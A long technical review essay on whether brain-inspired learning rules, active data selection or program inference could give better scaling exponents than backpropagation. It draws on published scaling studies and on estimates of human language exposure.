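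Some brain-inspired rules do something similar to preconditioning. For example, Innocenti showed that predictive coding implicitly uses the curvature of the loss. Judging by the evidence from language models, this might make a brain-inspired learner perhaps twice as data-efficient, but there is little reason to expect it to change the exponent.

### Choosing which data to learn from

A learner that chooses its own data can improve far faster than one that takes examples at random. Suppose the correct label is "no" below some threshold between 0 and 1 and "yes" above it. After n random examples, the nearest ones on either side of the threshold are typically about 1/n away, so finding it to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labels. A learner that chooses its examples first requests the label at 0.5, then at 0.75 if that label is "no", and so on, halving the remaining interval each time.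 Ten labels reduce the interval to 1/1,024. Finding the threshold to within a millionth takes about a million labels if the examples are random and 20 if the learner chooses them.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls this an exponential speedup, and it changes the form of the learning curve as well as the exponent. The comparison assumes that every label is correct. If answers become less reliable near the threshold, as they often do, each halving can take more questions than the last.

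The count of 10 also leaves out the examples that a learner must already have collected if it can't invent its own questions. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes how such a learner can do as well with only log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels as with the labels of m random examples, by searching through m unlabelled examples for the point where the label changes. This saves on labels, which can be expensive, but the learner still needs all m examples.

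The gain also depends on what is being learned. The answer at 0.5 rules out half the line because all the labels depend on one threshold. If the data consist of unrelated facts, each answer reveals only one. A learner that looked up the n most common facts would leave an unseen share of about n^−a, compared with n^(−a/(1+a)) under random exposure. With a = 1, looking facts up doubles the exponent from 1/2 to 1, but the curve is still a power law.

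#### Pruning a dataset

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) applied a related idea to existing data. They analysed a perceptron, a simple learner that separates two classes with a flat boundary. When it trains on n random examples, its error falls as 1/n, because fewer and fewer new examples land close enough to the boundary to be informative. So they ranked the examples by distance from the boundary and kept only the closest, which are the hardest.

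If the learner keeps a fixed fraction of the examples, say a tenth, the error falls quickly at first but then goes back to falling as 1/n, with only a better coefficient. If the fraction shrinks as the pool of examples grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, because each one still provides a fixed amount of information. This requires a very accurate ranking. The learner ranks examples with a preliminary boundary, and if that boundary is 10 degrees away from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further benefit and the power law returns. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

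In experiments with image networks, error fell faster than a power law as the number of kept examples grew. But the savings were modest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ranking methods on ImageNet. Most performed poorly, and the best could discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy, which is equivalent to having 1.25 times as much data.

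As with the threshold, these curves leave out the examples the learner inspected and discarded. Pruning could therefore improve the exponent for training compute without reducing how much experience a learner needs.

Later work has made aggressive pruning look harder. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) points out that most methods that score examples one by one do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less. Ayed and Hayou proved that this can happen because the hardest examples are not typical of the data, so a model trained on them can settle on a wrong answer that no amount of extra data corrects. Choosing a tenth of the kept examples at random fixed the problem in a simple test, but they don't claim that this beats a power law.

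*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which a small curated dataset beats the full one and confirms the predictions on ImageNet. Whether curation helps depends on how much data there is and how good it is, so the success of a small curated dataset doesn't imply a better exponent.

Tests on language models suggest that filtering matters less at larger scales. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks web documents by how well they match a set of benchmark tasks. Keeping the top 3% worked best for training runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping the top 30% worked best for runs of 10²³ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) estimates when models trained on large pools of web text overtake those trained on RefinedWeb, a filtered dataset. It predicts that they do so in all cases except some with 80-million-parameter models. The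 perceptron theory recommends the opposite, pruning more severely as the pool grows. These results don't refute it, because the filters select for relevance or quality, not difficulty.

An animal that decides where to look chooses its data before they arrive, so it is closer to the threshold learner than to someone pruning a dataset. Choosing data this way is the most plausible way for a brain to have a better data exponent than a language model that reads whatever text its developers supply. But the advantage wouldn't depend on a brain-like learning rule, since a transformer that could ask questions or run experiments might have it too.

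### Inference over programs

Byrnes gave probabilistic program inference as an example of a different kind of algorithm, and there is a theoretical guarantee for it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have generated its data. It gives a program of k bits an initial weight of about 2^−k, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then raises the weight of programs that predicted the data well, and predicts the next observation with a weighted average of their predictions.

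Suppose the true source of a sequence of zeros and ones is a program of k bits. The predictor gave that program a weight of at least 2^−k, so the probability it assigns to any sequence is at least 2^−k times the true probability. Taking logarithms, its total reducible loss over the whole sequence is at most k ln 2 on average, however long the sequence is. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 puts a similar limit on the total squared error:

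**Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (k ln 2)/2**

M_t is the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 at step t, μ_t is the true probability, and E is the average over the sequences the source could produce. If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the total squared error is at most 347, even over a trillion observations. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) explains that the limit depends only on the complexity of the source.

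A slow power law can't satisfy a limit like this. If the reducible loss at step t were t^−0.3, the total would be about 23,000 after a million observations and 360 million after a trillion. The total grows without limit for any power law with an exponent of 1 or less, so the ideal predictor must eventually learn faster than all of them on any source that a finite program can describe. If the source involves no randomness, the predictor's error is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

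How soon this happens depends on the length of the program. Under the Epoch AI fit, a transformer of unlimited size would have a data term of 0.0752 after 1.4 trillion tokens. If that formula held from the start, the reducible loss over all the tokens would add up to about 1.7 × 10¹¹ nats, or 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits. Solomonoff's limit guarantees a lower total only if the shortest program for the text is smaller than that, which is about 30 gigabytes. Nobody knows how long that program is. The rules of grammar and arithmetic might fit in a small one, but names, dates and other unrelated facts take up space in any program that predicts them. On data that is mostly such facts, the guarantee is weak until the learner has seen a great many of them.

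#### What the ideal costs

One objection is that nobody can build this predictor, because it would have to know what every program eventually outputs, including programs that run forever without outputting anything. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* calls it uncomputable, but shows that computable versions are possible if the predictor considers only a restricted class of sources.

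Leonid Levin's universal search is a computable way to approximate it. It runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time, so finding a program of k bits takes about 2^k times as long as running it. Searching 2⁷⁹ programs at one operation each would take about 6 × 10²³ operations, as many as Chinchilla's training run. A 79-bit program is about as long as ten characters of text, and each additional character would multiply the number of operations by 256.

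Practical systems reduce this computation by searching a much smaller set of programs or by using a neural network to suggest promising ones. The first approach fails if the set doesn't include a good program. The second needs data to train the neural network, which cancels some of the data savings. Both approaches learn from fewer examples but do more computation on each one.

The same reply applies to the brain, which can't run an exhaustive search either. It could still learn efficiently if evolution had given it a small set of possible explanations that suited its environment. Its exponent would then depend on how well those explanations suited the task, so an advantage in learning about physical objects might not carry over to learning chemistry from a textbook.

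### When a different exponent is credible

A learner could plausibly have a better data exponent if it extracts information that a transformer misses from each example. It might do so by choosing examples that rule out many possible explanations at once, or by correctly assuming that a simple rule explains the data. This requires the data to have some structure. A brain-inspired learning rule that moves the same network towards the same solution more efficiently is much less likely to improve the exponent, because in language models such improvements have mostly changed the coefficient.

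The advantage must also grow with scale in experiments that tune both learners at every size and count every example they inspect. If the data exponent were 0.37 for a transformer and 0.45 for a brain-like learner, the advantage would triple each time the data term fell to a tenth of its previous value.

A larger data exponent reduces training compute only if the extra work per example doesn't cancel the saving from using fewer examples. If a program learner had twice the transformer's data exponent and the same data term after one example, it would need only √D examples to match a transformer trained on D. If the transformer trained on a trillion examples, the program learner would need a million. It would use less compute in total only if it used less than a million times as much per example.

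## Scaling curves measured for brain-inspired methods

Only experiments can show whether an approximate learning rule falls further behind as networks grow, but most compare a brain-inspired method with backpropagation at a single network size. Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022) were the first to fit a scaling law to an alternative to backpropagation, in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*. They tested direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error to every layer through fixed random weights, and found that it scaled much worse than backpropagation.

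### Direct feedback alignment on language models

Filipovich and colleagues trained transformers with 57 million to 509 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of English web text, using both methods and tuning the optimizer settings separately for each. They also trained only the top layer of some networks, to check whether direct feedback alignment was teaching the lower layers anything. For each method, they fitted a power law to the lowest loss any network reached at each compute budget.

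| Method | Compute exponent | Fall in loss with 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.071 | 15% | 17,000 times as much |
| Direct feedback alignment | 0.040 | 9% | 34 million times as much |
| Top layer only | 0.019 | 4% | 7 × 10¹⁵ times as much |

The last column only illustrates how far apart the exponents are, since the irreducible loss of real text would prevent any learner from halving its loss repeatedly. The exponents are more reliable than the constants that set the height of each curve, because the printed formula multiplies compute by the constant, but the three methods rank in the reported order only if one divides compute by it.

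Direct feedback alignment did much better than training only the top layer, so the lower layers were learning something useful. But its loss was higher than backpropagation's at every compute budget, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

The comparison favored direct feedback alignment. The method passes the error back with one random projection, so the team counted only 4ND operations for it instead of the usual 6ND. It still did worse than backpropagation when they counted only the 2ND operations of the forward pass, as if special hardware did the rest. They also used ordinary backpropagation inside each transformer block and random feedback only between blocks, without counting the extra computation. This lowered the loss significantly, so a version with no backpropagation would have done worse.

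The fitted formula has no term for irreducible loss, but that omission alone can't explain direct feedback alignment's lower exponent. If both methods had the same irreducible loss, and their reducible losses fell with the same exponent, the irreducible part would be a smaller share of the worse method's loss. Its total loss would then fall by a larger percentage for the same increase in compute, so its fitted exponent would be higher. Direct feedback alignment had a higher loss but a lower exponent, so either its reducible loss falls more slowly or its irreducible loss is higher.

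The experiment had other limits. The largest network was only nine times the size of the smallest. The team explored learning-rate schedules less fully than Hoffmann and colleagues had, but thought the gap was too large for this to matter much. The curves also combine the effects of model size and data, so they don't show which of the two exponents is worse.

### Later versions of feedback alignment

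Three of the four researchers later helped train a transformer with 1.07 billion parameters, using scattered laser light to do the random projections (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024, *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*). About 330 million of the parameters received the feedback directly. The network was twice the size of the largest in the 2022 experiment, but it adds little to the scaling evidence because it was trained on only 1.2 million tokens of film dialogue, or about one token for every 900 parameters, and could read only 24 tokens at a time. Training took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for backpropagation in the same configuration. The team studied how training time scales, but not how loss does.

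Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, attribute the poor performance of direct feedback alignment to its fixed feedback weights. The correct feedback for a layer depends on what the later layers do with its current output, which a fixed matrix can't capture. In their version, each layer has a small extra network that learns to predict the correct answer from that layer's output. The slope of this network determines how the error reaches the layer.

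On ImageNet, a small vision transformer classified 73.6% of images correctly with backpropagation, 0.7% with direct feedback alignment and 66.3% with the new version, which again used backpropagation within large sections of the network. When Lin and colleagues divided a 32-layer image network into 16 sections instead of four, its accuracy on a set of small images in 100 classes fell from 55.4% to 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for backpropagation through the whole network. The new version is much better than the one that produced the exponent of 0.040, and its own exponent could be better too, but an exponent can't be measured from one network size.

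### Spiking language models

The most careful scaling study of a brain-inspired language model tests one that uses brain-like signals, called spikes. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained spiking versions of RWKV, a recurrent language model, with 58 million to about one billion parameters. At each of four compute budgets, they varied the model size to find the one with the lowest loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done. They repeated the procedure for ordinary RWKV and for a transformer, using the same data.

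| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer loss | RWKV loss | Spiking RWKV loss | Loss due to spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 | 0.338 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 | 0.305 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 | 0.266 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 | 0.225 |

The best size for the spiking model grew with training compute C as C^0.56, close to the C^0.50 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for transformers. When Saunders and colleagues excluded embedding parameters, the exponent rose to 0.75, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Changing which parameters are counted therefore reproduces nearly all of the difference between the two earlier studies. The fitted curve also predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, ten times the largest budget in the fit, and the actual loss was 2.76.

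Spiking and ordinary RWKV could have the same scaling exponent even though the gap between their losses shrinks at larger budgets. If two learners have the same exponent and irreducible loss but different coefficients, the gap between them shrinks in proportion to their reducible losses. Assuming an irreducible loss of 1.8, about the value in the Epoch AI fit, reducible loss fell by 34% between the smallest and largest budgets for both models, and the gap between them fell by 33%. The 1.8 figure comes from different text. A lower value would make the spiking model's exponent look slightly better, and a higher one would make it look slightly worse. The simplest interpretation is still that spiking worsens the coefficient without changing the exponent.

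The gap between the spiking and ordinary models shrank by about 0.075 for each tenfold increase in compute. If it kept shrinking in equal steps, it would disappear at about 10²² FLOP, but if it kept shrinking by equal proportions, about 0.10 would remain at that scale. Four compute budgets are too few to tell which of the two readings is right, and the ordinary models had only one run per configuration.

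The spiking model with 10¹⁹ FLOP did about as well as ordinary RWKV would with 2.4 × 10¹⁸, so spiking required about four times as much compute. A suitable chip could recover some of this by skipping silent neurons. About 36% of the neurons fired in well-trained models, so skipping the rest would reduce computation by a factor of less than three, although a spike also replaces a multiplication with a simpler addition.

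The study shows that brain-like signals can leave the exponent about the same, but it doesn't test a brain-like learning rule, because all these models learned by backpropagation with surrogate gradients.

### Brain-inspired language architectures

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) describes a more radical change to a language model's design, a network of neurons that interact locally. As the model reads, a Hebbian rule temporarily changes the connections between neurons, and these changes serve as its working memory. At sizes from 10 million to one billion parameters, the model performed about as well as transformers of the same size trained on the same data, and Kosowski and colleagues report that its scaling laws are like a transformer's.

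The lasting weights, however, come from ordinary training, and the paper gives backpropagation as an example. The Dragon Hatchling is therefore good evidence that a more brain-like architecture can keep up with a transformer over a hundredfold range of sizes, but it provides no evidence about Hebbian training.

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) compares an architecture called Thought Gestalt with GPT-2, an early transformer language model. With 12 million training tokens, GPT-2 had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 50.9 and Thought Gestalt 49.5. With 50 million, they had 24.0 and 23.2. Converting these to losses and fitting a power law through the two endpoints, without a floor, gives data exponents of 0.149 for GPT-2 and 0.151 for Thought Gestalt. The same calculation for models with 0.34 million to 21 million parameters gives parameter exponents of 0.079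 and 0.080.

Thought Gestalt therefore has almost the same exponents as GPT-2 and a slightly better coefficient. Part of its advantage may come from information about where sentences end, because GPT-2 improved from 24.0 to 23.7 when its input included sentence boundaries. The experiments were tiny, but they fit the usual pattern for new architectures in deep learning.

### How far other learning rules have got

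The hardest task a rule can manage is a rough substitute for a scaling curve when the rule has none. Al Mubasher and Awad collected the best results for each type of rule, and newer papers have improved on some of them. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that networks classified correctly on the first guess.

| Learning rule | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
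| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Product feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Equilibrium propagation in a predictive coding network | VGG10 | 66.2% | 67.7% |
| Direct feedback alignment with learned feedback | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| Forward-Forward variant | Not given | 26.2% | 76.2% (ResNet-50) |
| Direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny | 0.7% | 73.6% |

Weight Mirror trains the backward weights to match the forward ones, and product feedback alignment has much the same effect less directly. Forward-Forward has no backward pass and trains each layer separately to respond differently to real and false examples. The rows are hard to compare with one another because they use different networks and training recipes, but the rules that closely reproduce the gradient perform nearly as well as backpropagation, while the others fall far behind it.

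#### Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

In October 2025, Innocenti still described large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge for predictive coding and other local rules, "let alone large language models trained on trillions of tokens". *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) reported results on full-size ImageNet the following June. The network's top five guesses missed the correct label for 13.2% of images, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation.

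They achieved this mostly by estimating the gradient better. Predictive coding usually fixes the output at or near the correct answer. They instead nudged the output slightly towards that answer and then away from it, and compared the two settled states. The two methods performed about equally well on a small set of images with 100 classes, but nudging was significantly better on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. The usual method's weakness appeared only on the harder task, as in Rosenbaum's experiments.

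The same happened in the comparison with backpropagation. On four smaller image datasets, the first-guess error rates of Kerjan and colleagues' networks were within half a percentage point of backpropagation's. On full-size ImageNet, with a deeper network, the gap was about 1.5 points. The larger gap could be the beginning of a difference in scaling or a fixed penalty that further tuning would remove.

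Compute may be a bigger problem for the method than accuracy. Settling worked best with about as many steps as the network had layers, so each update takes more compute as networks get deeper. If a network's depth and width grow in proportion, its depth grows as the cube root of N. If each settling step takes about as much compute as a pass through the network, training compute then grows as N^(4/3)D instead of ND. With the Epoch AI constants, the exponent for reducible loss against compute would fall from 0.18 to 0.15, even if the method learned as much from each example as backpropagation does. Hardware that settled by itself might avoid this extra compute, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether such hardware could run their method efficiently.

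#### Hebbian rules

Purely local rules have mostly been tested at small scales. In *Hebbian learning the local structure of language*, Eugenio (2025) built a Hebbian model that learns to find the words in text written without spaces. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) tests another biologically motivated rule in networks with up to ten hidden layers. The rule came within 0.27% of backpropagation in shallow networks, but only when backpropagation trained the output layer.

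The survey by Al Mubasher and Awad includes a more promising rule, based on dendrites, that trained transformers competitively on small image datasets and subsets of ImageNet, but not on full ImageNet. They conclude that strictly local rules scale worse than backpropagation, but say this would need revising if such a rule matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a GPT-class language model with comparable compute. Even that result would cover only one scale, which is too little to establish a scaling curve.

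#### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies imitate natural selection, not the brain, but they also avoid backpropagation. An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's parameters slightly at random, and scores all the copies on the same data. It then moves the original parameters in the direction of the changes that scored well.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used this method to train a small recurrent language model from scratch, with between two and about a million copies per update. Performance improved greatly with more copies, and the best loss was 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer of the same width and depth, trained with backpropagation, reached 3.58. However, the evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer used plain gradient descent instead of a stronger optimizer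 such as Adam. Sarkar and colleagues credit Andreas Kirsch with finding a log-linear relationship between the model's loss and the number of operations. Over a short range, such a relationship is hard to tell apart from a power law with a small exponent.

According to their theory, if the random changes are small enough, the average update approaches the gradient as the number of parameters grows. Evolution strategies are therefore another way of approximating the gradient. A larger population of copies gives a better approximation from the same data but takes much more compute. *EA4LLM* (2025) also applies evolution strategies to pretraining, scoring each copy by the probability it assigns to the correct tokens.

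### Unsuitable hardware

One defence of brain-inspired rules is that today's hardware suits backpropagation. Graphics chips are built for the large matrix multiplications on batches of data that backpropagation needs. Al Mubasher and Awad explain that rules with sparse, local and asynchronous updates use these chips inefficiently, and they think backpropagation is dominant partly because it fits the hardware.

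This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of training time, but it does much less to explain a worse scaling exponent, because a chip changes how efficiently an operation runs, not what the network learns from it. With exponents of 0.071 for backpropagation and 0.040 for direct feedback alignment, direct feedback alignment must increase its compute about 60-fold to match each tenfold increase in backpropagation's. Suppose the two methods reached equal loss on equal budgets, and new hardware then let direct feedback alignment run a thousand times as many operations on the same budget. Backpropagation would catch up once both budgets had grown about 7,400-fold.

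The hardware built so far has not provided an advantage of that size for training. Wang and colleagues compared times on networks of up to 96 layers, and at that depth the optical system took 13.09 milliseconds per example and backpropagation took 13.39. Brain-like chips have been up to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary processors on one specialised problem, according to Al Mubasher and Awad, but researchers still train large spiking networks on graphics chips. Better hardware could help indirectly by making it cheap enough to develop local rules at large scale.

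### Too little tuning

Researchers have spent decades choosing architectures, optimizers and settings that work well with backpropagation, and very little time doing the same for its rivals. Wang and colleagues trained a large network to predict climate data with settings adapted to direct feedback alignment. Backpropagation did much worse than direct feedback alignment, and they attributed the gap partly to the settings. Likewise, if an experimenter tested a new rule with settings that suit backpropagation, they could easily blame the rule for poor results that the settings caused.

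Recent progress also supports the tuning explanation. Learned feedback raised the accuracy of direct feedback alignment on ImageNet from 0.7% to 66.3%, and predictive coding went from small images to ImageNet within a year. A forecast extrapolated from the earlier versions would have been far too pessimistic.

But bad tuning is unlikely to fully explain the exponent of 0.040, and plain direct feedback alignment probably does scale worse than backpropagation. Filipovich and colleagues tuned both methods, modified direct feedback alignment in four ways to improve it, and tried many other ideas that failed to close the gap. The gap also grew with compute, as expected if random feedback gets less accurate in larger networks.

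Weight Mirror, learned feedback and Kerjan and colleagues' nudging all improve the better brain-inspired rules by bringing their updates closer to the true gradient. If this continues, more tuning should let these rules match backpropagation's scaling law, but there is little sign that it would let them beat it. There are too few large experiments on purely local rules to say how much of their gap with backpropagation comes from a lack of research.

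### Algorithms not yet discovered

The result for direct feedback alignment supports Byrnes's claim in a narrow sense. Two learning rules had different compute exponents on the same text and the same type of network, so the data alone did not determine the curve. But the brain-inspired rule was the worse of the two, and it may not have learned the structure within its reach as quickly as the text theory requires of a competent learner.

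The scaling results for these methods are much weaker evidence about how an undiscovered algorithm would scale. When direct feedback alignment, predictive coding or equilibrium propagation does badly, it is usually because it approximates the gradient poorly. An algorithm that searched for programs, or learned in some way nobody has thought of, might have no gradient to approximate.

The experiments also changed only one part of a deep network at a time. Filipovich and colleagues trained a transformer with a different learning rule, though transformers became popular because they work well with backpropagation. Saunders and colleagues added spikes to a network that still learned by backpropagation. In both cases the researchers chose the training text. If the brain's advantage comes from a learning rule, an architecture and a way of gathering data that work well only together, these experiments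 would not reveal it.

The brain's learning algorithm, whatever it is, works well enough to learn language and vision in a very large network. A rule that fails on ImageNet is therefore a poor candidate for that algorithm, at least on its own. Its bad scaling curve is evidence that researchers have guessed wrong about the brain, but only weak evidence about how the brain's actual algorithm would scale.

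## What the human brain's numbers can show

The human brain is the only brain-like learner known to work at full scale, so people have tried to estimate its scaling law from its number of synapses and amount of experience. Those numbers suggest that humans learn language from far less text than a transformer needs. But one brain gives only one point on a scaling curve, which isn't enough to tell whether the advantage comes from a better exponent or a better coefficient.

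### Synapses, seconds and words

Most estimates put the number of synapses in a human brain between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. In 2022, Beren Millidge, a researcher on predictive coding, made a lower estimate. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and Millidge assumed 1,000 synapses for each, the low end of a range that goes up to 10,000, which gives 16 trillion synapses. Nearly all of the brain's other 70 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where the most common type has only about five synapses, so Millidge put the whole brain at the equivalent of 10 to 30 trillion parameters. Estimates of N therefore differ by a factor of up to 100, even if each synapse counts as exactly one parameter.

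People often use 10⁹ seconds as a round number for the time it takes to reach adulthood, although 18 years is only 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the number of words a child hears by age five at about 50 million. At that rate, a child hears 100 million words by age ten and 180 million by 18. Someone who read without stopping for 80 years, at 250 words a minute, would read about 10 billion words, less than a hundredth of the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla.

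### The loss predicted for a child-sized dataset

Suppose a transformer had as many parameters as a brain has synapses, N = 10¹⁴, and trained on as many tokens as a child hears words, D = 10⁸. With the Epoch AI constants, the parameter term is 482.01/(10¹⁴)^0.3478 ≈ 0.007, and the data term is 2085.43/(10⁸)^0.3658 ≈ 2.47. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.82 gives a predicted loss of about 4.30.

| Constants | Brain-sized network, 100 million tokens | Chinchilla, 1.4 trillion tokens |
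|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 4.06 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 3.86 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.29 | 1.97 |

A loss of 4.29 is equivalent to guessing among about 73 equally likely tokens at every position, compared with seven for Chinchilla. Scarce data accounts for all of the difference. Changing the synapse count N to 10¹³ or 10¹⁵ moves the loss by less than 0.01, whereas halving the data would add 0.7. Counting 1.4 tokens per word, as in Kaplan and colleagues' text, would lower the predicted loss by about 0.3.

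The human brain's numbers don't show that brains follow a different scaling law, even though a transformer with those numbers would seem to be nearly useless and people obviously aren't. The formula doesn't reliably predict what such a transformer could do, and loss is a poor measure of human abilities.

### What deep networks can do with little data

The imaginary network is far outside the range of training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the formula. It has about 6,000 times as many parameters as their largest network and a fiftieth of the smallest amount of data they used, so it has only a millionth of a token per parameter. The formula was already failing at 0.4 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found five runs below that ratio with unexpectedly high losses and left them out of their main fit.

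Recent experiments have trained networks on amounts of data much closer to what a child receives. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, repeating the data several times. Extra data lowered the loss more in larger networks, whereas in the usual formula the reduction is the same at every size. The researchers fitted a new formula in which size and data interact, and it predicted the results of the 400-million-token runs with about a fifth of the usual formula's error.

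With 100 million tokens, the new formula gives an infinitely large network a loss of about 3.3, a point below the old formula's 4.29. The largest network actually trained came close, reaching 3.35, and 3.32 when it also trained on copies of the text with random tokens masked. The two formulas describe different collections of text, so the exact gap means little. Still, the old formula clearly exaggerates how badly a large network does with little data, partly because it assumes the network reads everything only once.

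Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Under the standard recipe, repeating the data too many times or using too many parameters made the networks overfit their training text, and the loss rose again. Raising the weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks (an ensemble) lowered the loss further, possibly because each network learns somewhat different features.

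| Recipe | Best loss with 200 million tokens | Data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with repeated data | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble of unlimited number and size | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations, but an actual ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each had the same effect as training on 3.75 times as much data. In *NanoGPT Slowrun* (Q Labs, 2026), an ensemble of ten networks, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard network would from a billion.

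These gains seem to come from better coefficients. When Kim and colleagues varied the data from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, all three recipes had exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and nearly the same floor, so the fivefold saving should persist with more data. The exponents are less trustworthy. Xu and colleagues' curve has an exponent of 0.125 and a floor of 0.31. At 1.4 trillion tokens, it would give a loss near 1.2, far below most estimates of the irreducible loss of text.

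Chinchilla trained on 14,000 times as many tokens as a child hears words by age ten. Cutting the training data tenfold would close about a quarter of that gap on a logarithmic scale and leave a factor of 1,400. However, using these ratios to compare how efficiently the two learn requires a task that the ten-year-old and Chinchilla do equally well, and nobody has specified one.

### Putting people and networks to the same test

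*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2026) says that even small models such as GPT-2 seem to predict text better than people do, though these models are far worse at most things people care about. A person could therefore have a high loss on web text and still converse and reason well. If so, human ability isn't evidence that the brain's loss is lower than the scaling-law formula predicts.

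Grammar is a better test. In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. They test many of these models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs from it by a single error. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

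The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and the combined judgement of a group of adults scores 96%. With ten times as many words, the model's error fell from 19% to 14%. If it kept falling by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, the model would match an individual at about 1.3 billion words (13 times the larger training set) and the group at over a trillion (about 13,000 times). This estimate is very rough because it rests on two points, but it shows how much the amount of data needed depends on which human score is the target.

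The 86% also makes the model look somewhat more data-efficient than it is. Most networks in the review trained on the same text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. A third of the winning model's text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a much larger language model, so some of what the winning model learned came indirectly from a much bigger dataset.

Networks do worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. On a test of these, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. On forming questions, it scored barely above chance whether trained on 10 or 50 million words. Wilcox (2025) is more hopeful, concluding from the first BabyLM challenge that networks can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a human-like way. Deep learning seems able to learn most ordinary grammar from as many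 words as a child hears, but it still lacks something that children have.

### A different algorithm

Byrnes would attribute this to the brain running a better learning algorithm. This is possible in principle, since an ideal program learner needs very few examples when a short program explains the data. A better algorithm would also explain why children master constructions that networks trained on limited data don't.

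Gwern doubts that the brain has a better learning algorithm than backpropagation, because no proposed biological learning rule has clearly beaten backpropagation and because the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain with no major new mechanism. The first point is weak because the proposed rules may be wrong guesses about the brain. The second only counts against an algorithm unique to humans, since mammals, or all vertebrates, could share an excellent algorithm that humans run on a larger scale.

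Gwern's better argument is that networks and brains often look about equally efficient when they learn from the same data. One example compares transformers with chicks raised in virtual reality. This is the right kind of experiment, though it provides evidence about basic vision in a bird, not about language. Comparing an adult with an untrained network is much less fair, because an adult who learns a new game in an hour draws on decades of other experience. Networks with prior training also learn new subjects from less data. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing language model on mathematics, an ensemble given 4 billion tokens scored higher than a single model given 73 billion.

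### Inheritance from evolution

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has more than 16,000 synapses for every bit, so evolution can't have set their strengths one by one. It could still have supplied a good architecture, useful goals and a few strong assumptions about the world, all of which can be encoded in relatively few bits.

The failures on rare constructions fit this explanation well. Since the 1960s, Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued that children must inherit some constraints on grammar, because the sentences they hear are compatible with too many possible rules. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither prove nor refute this argument. A network could fail because it lacks these inherited constraints or because it lacks something more general.

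Gwern finds little sign that humans inherit useful knowledge. Some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to crawl. People also learn algebra and chess, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically.

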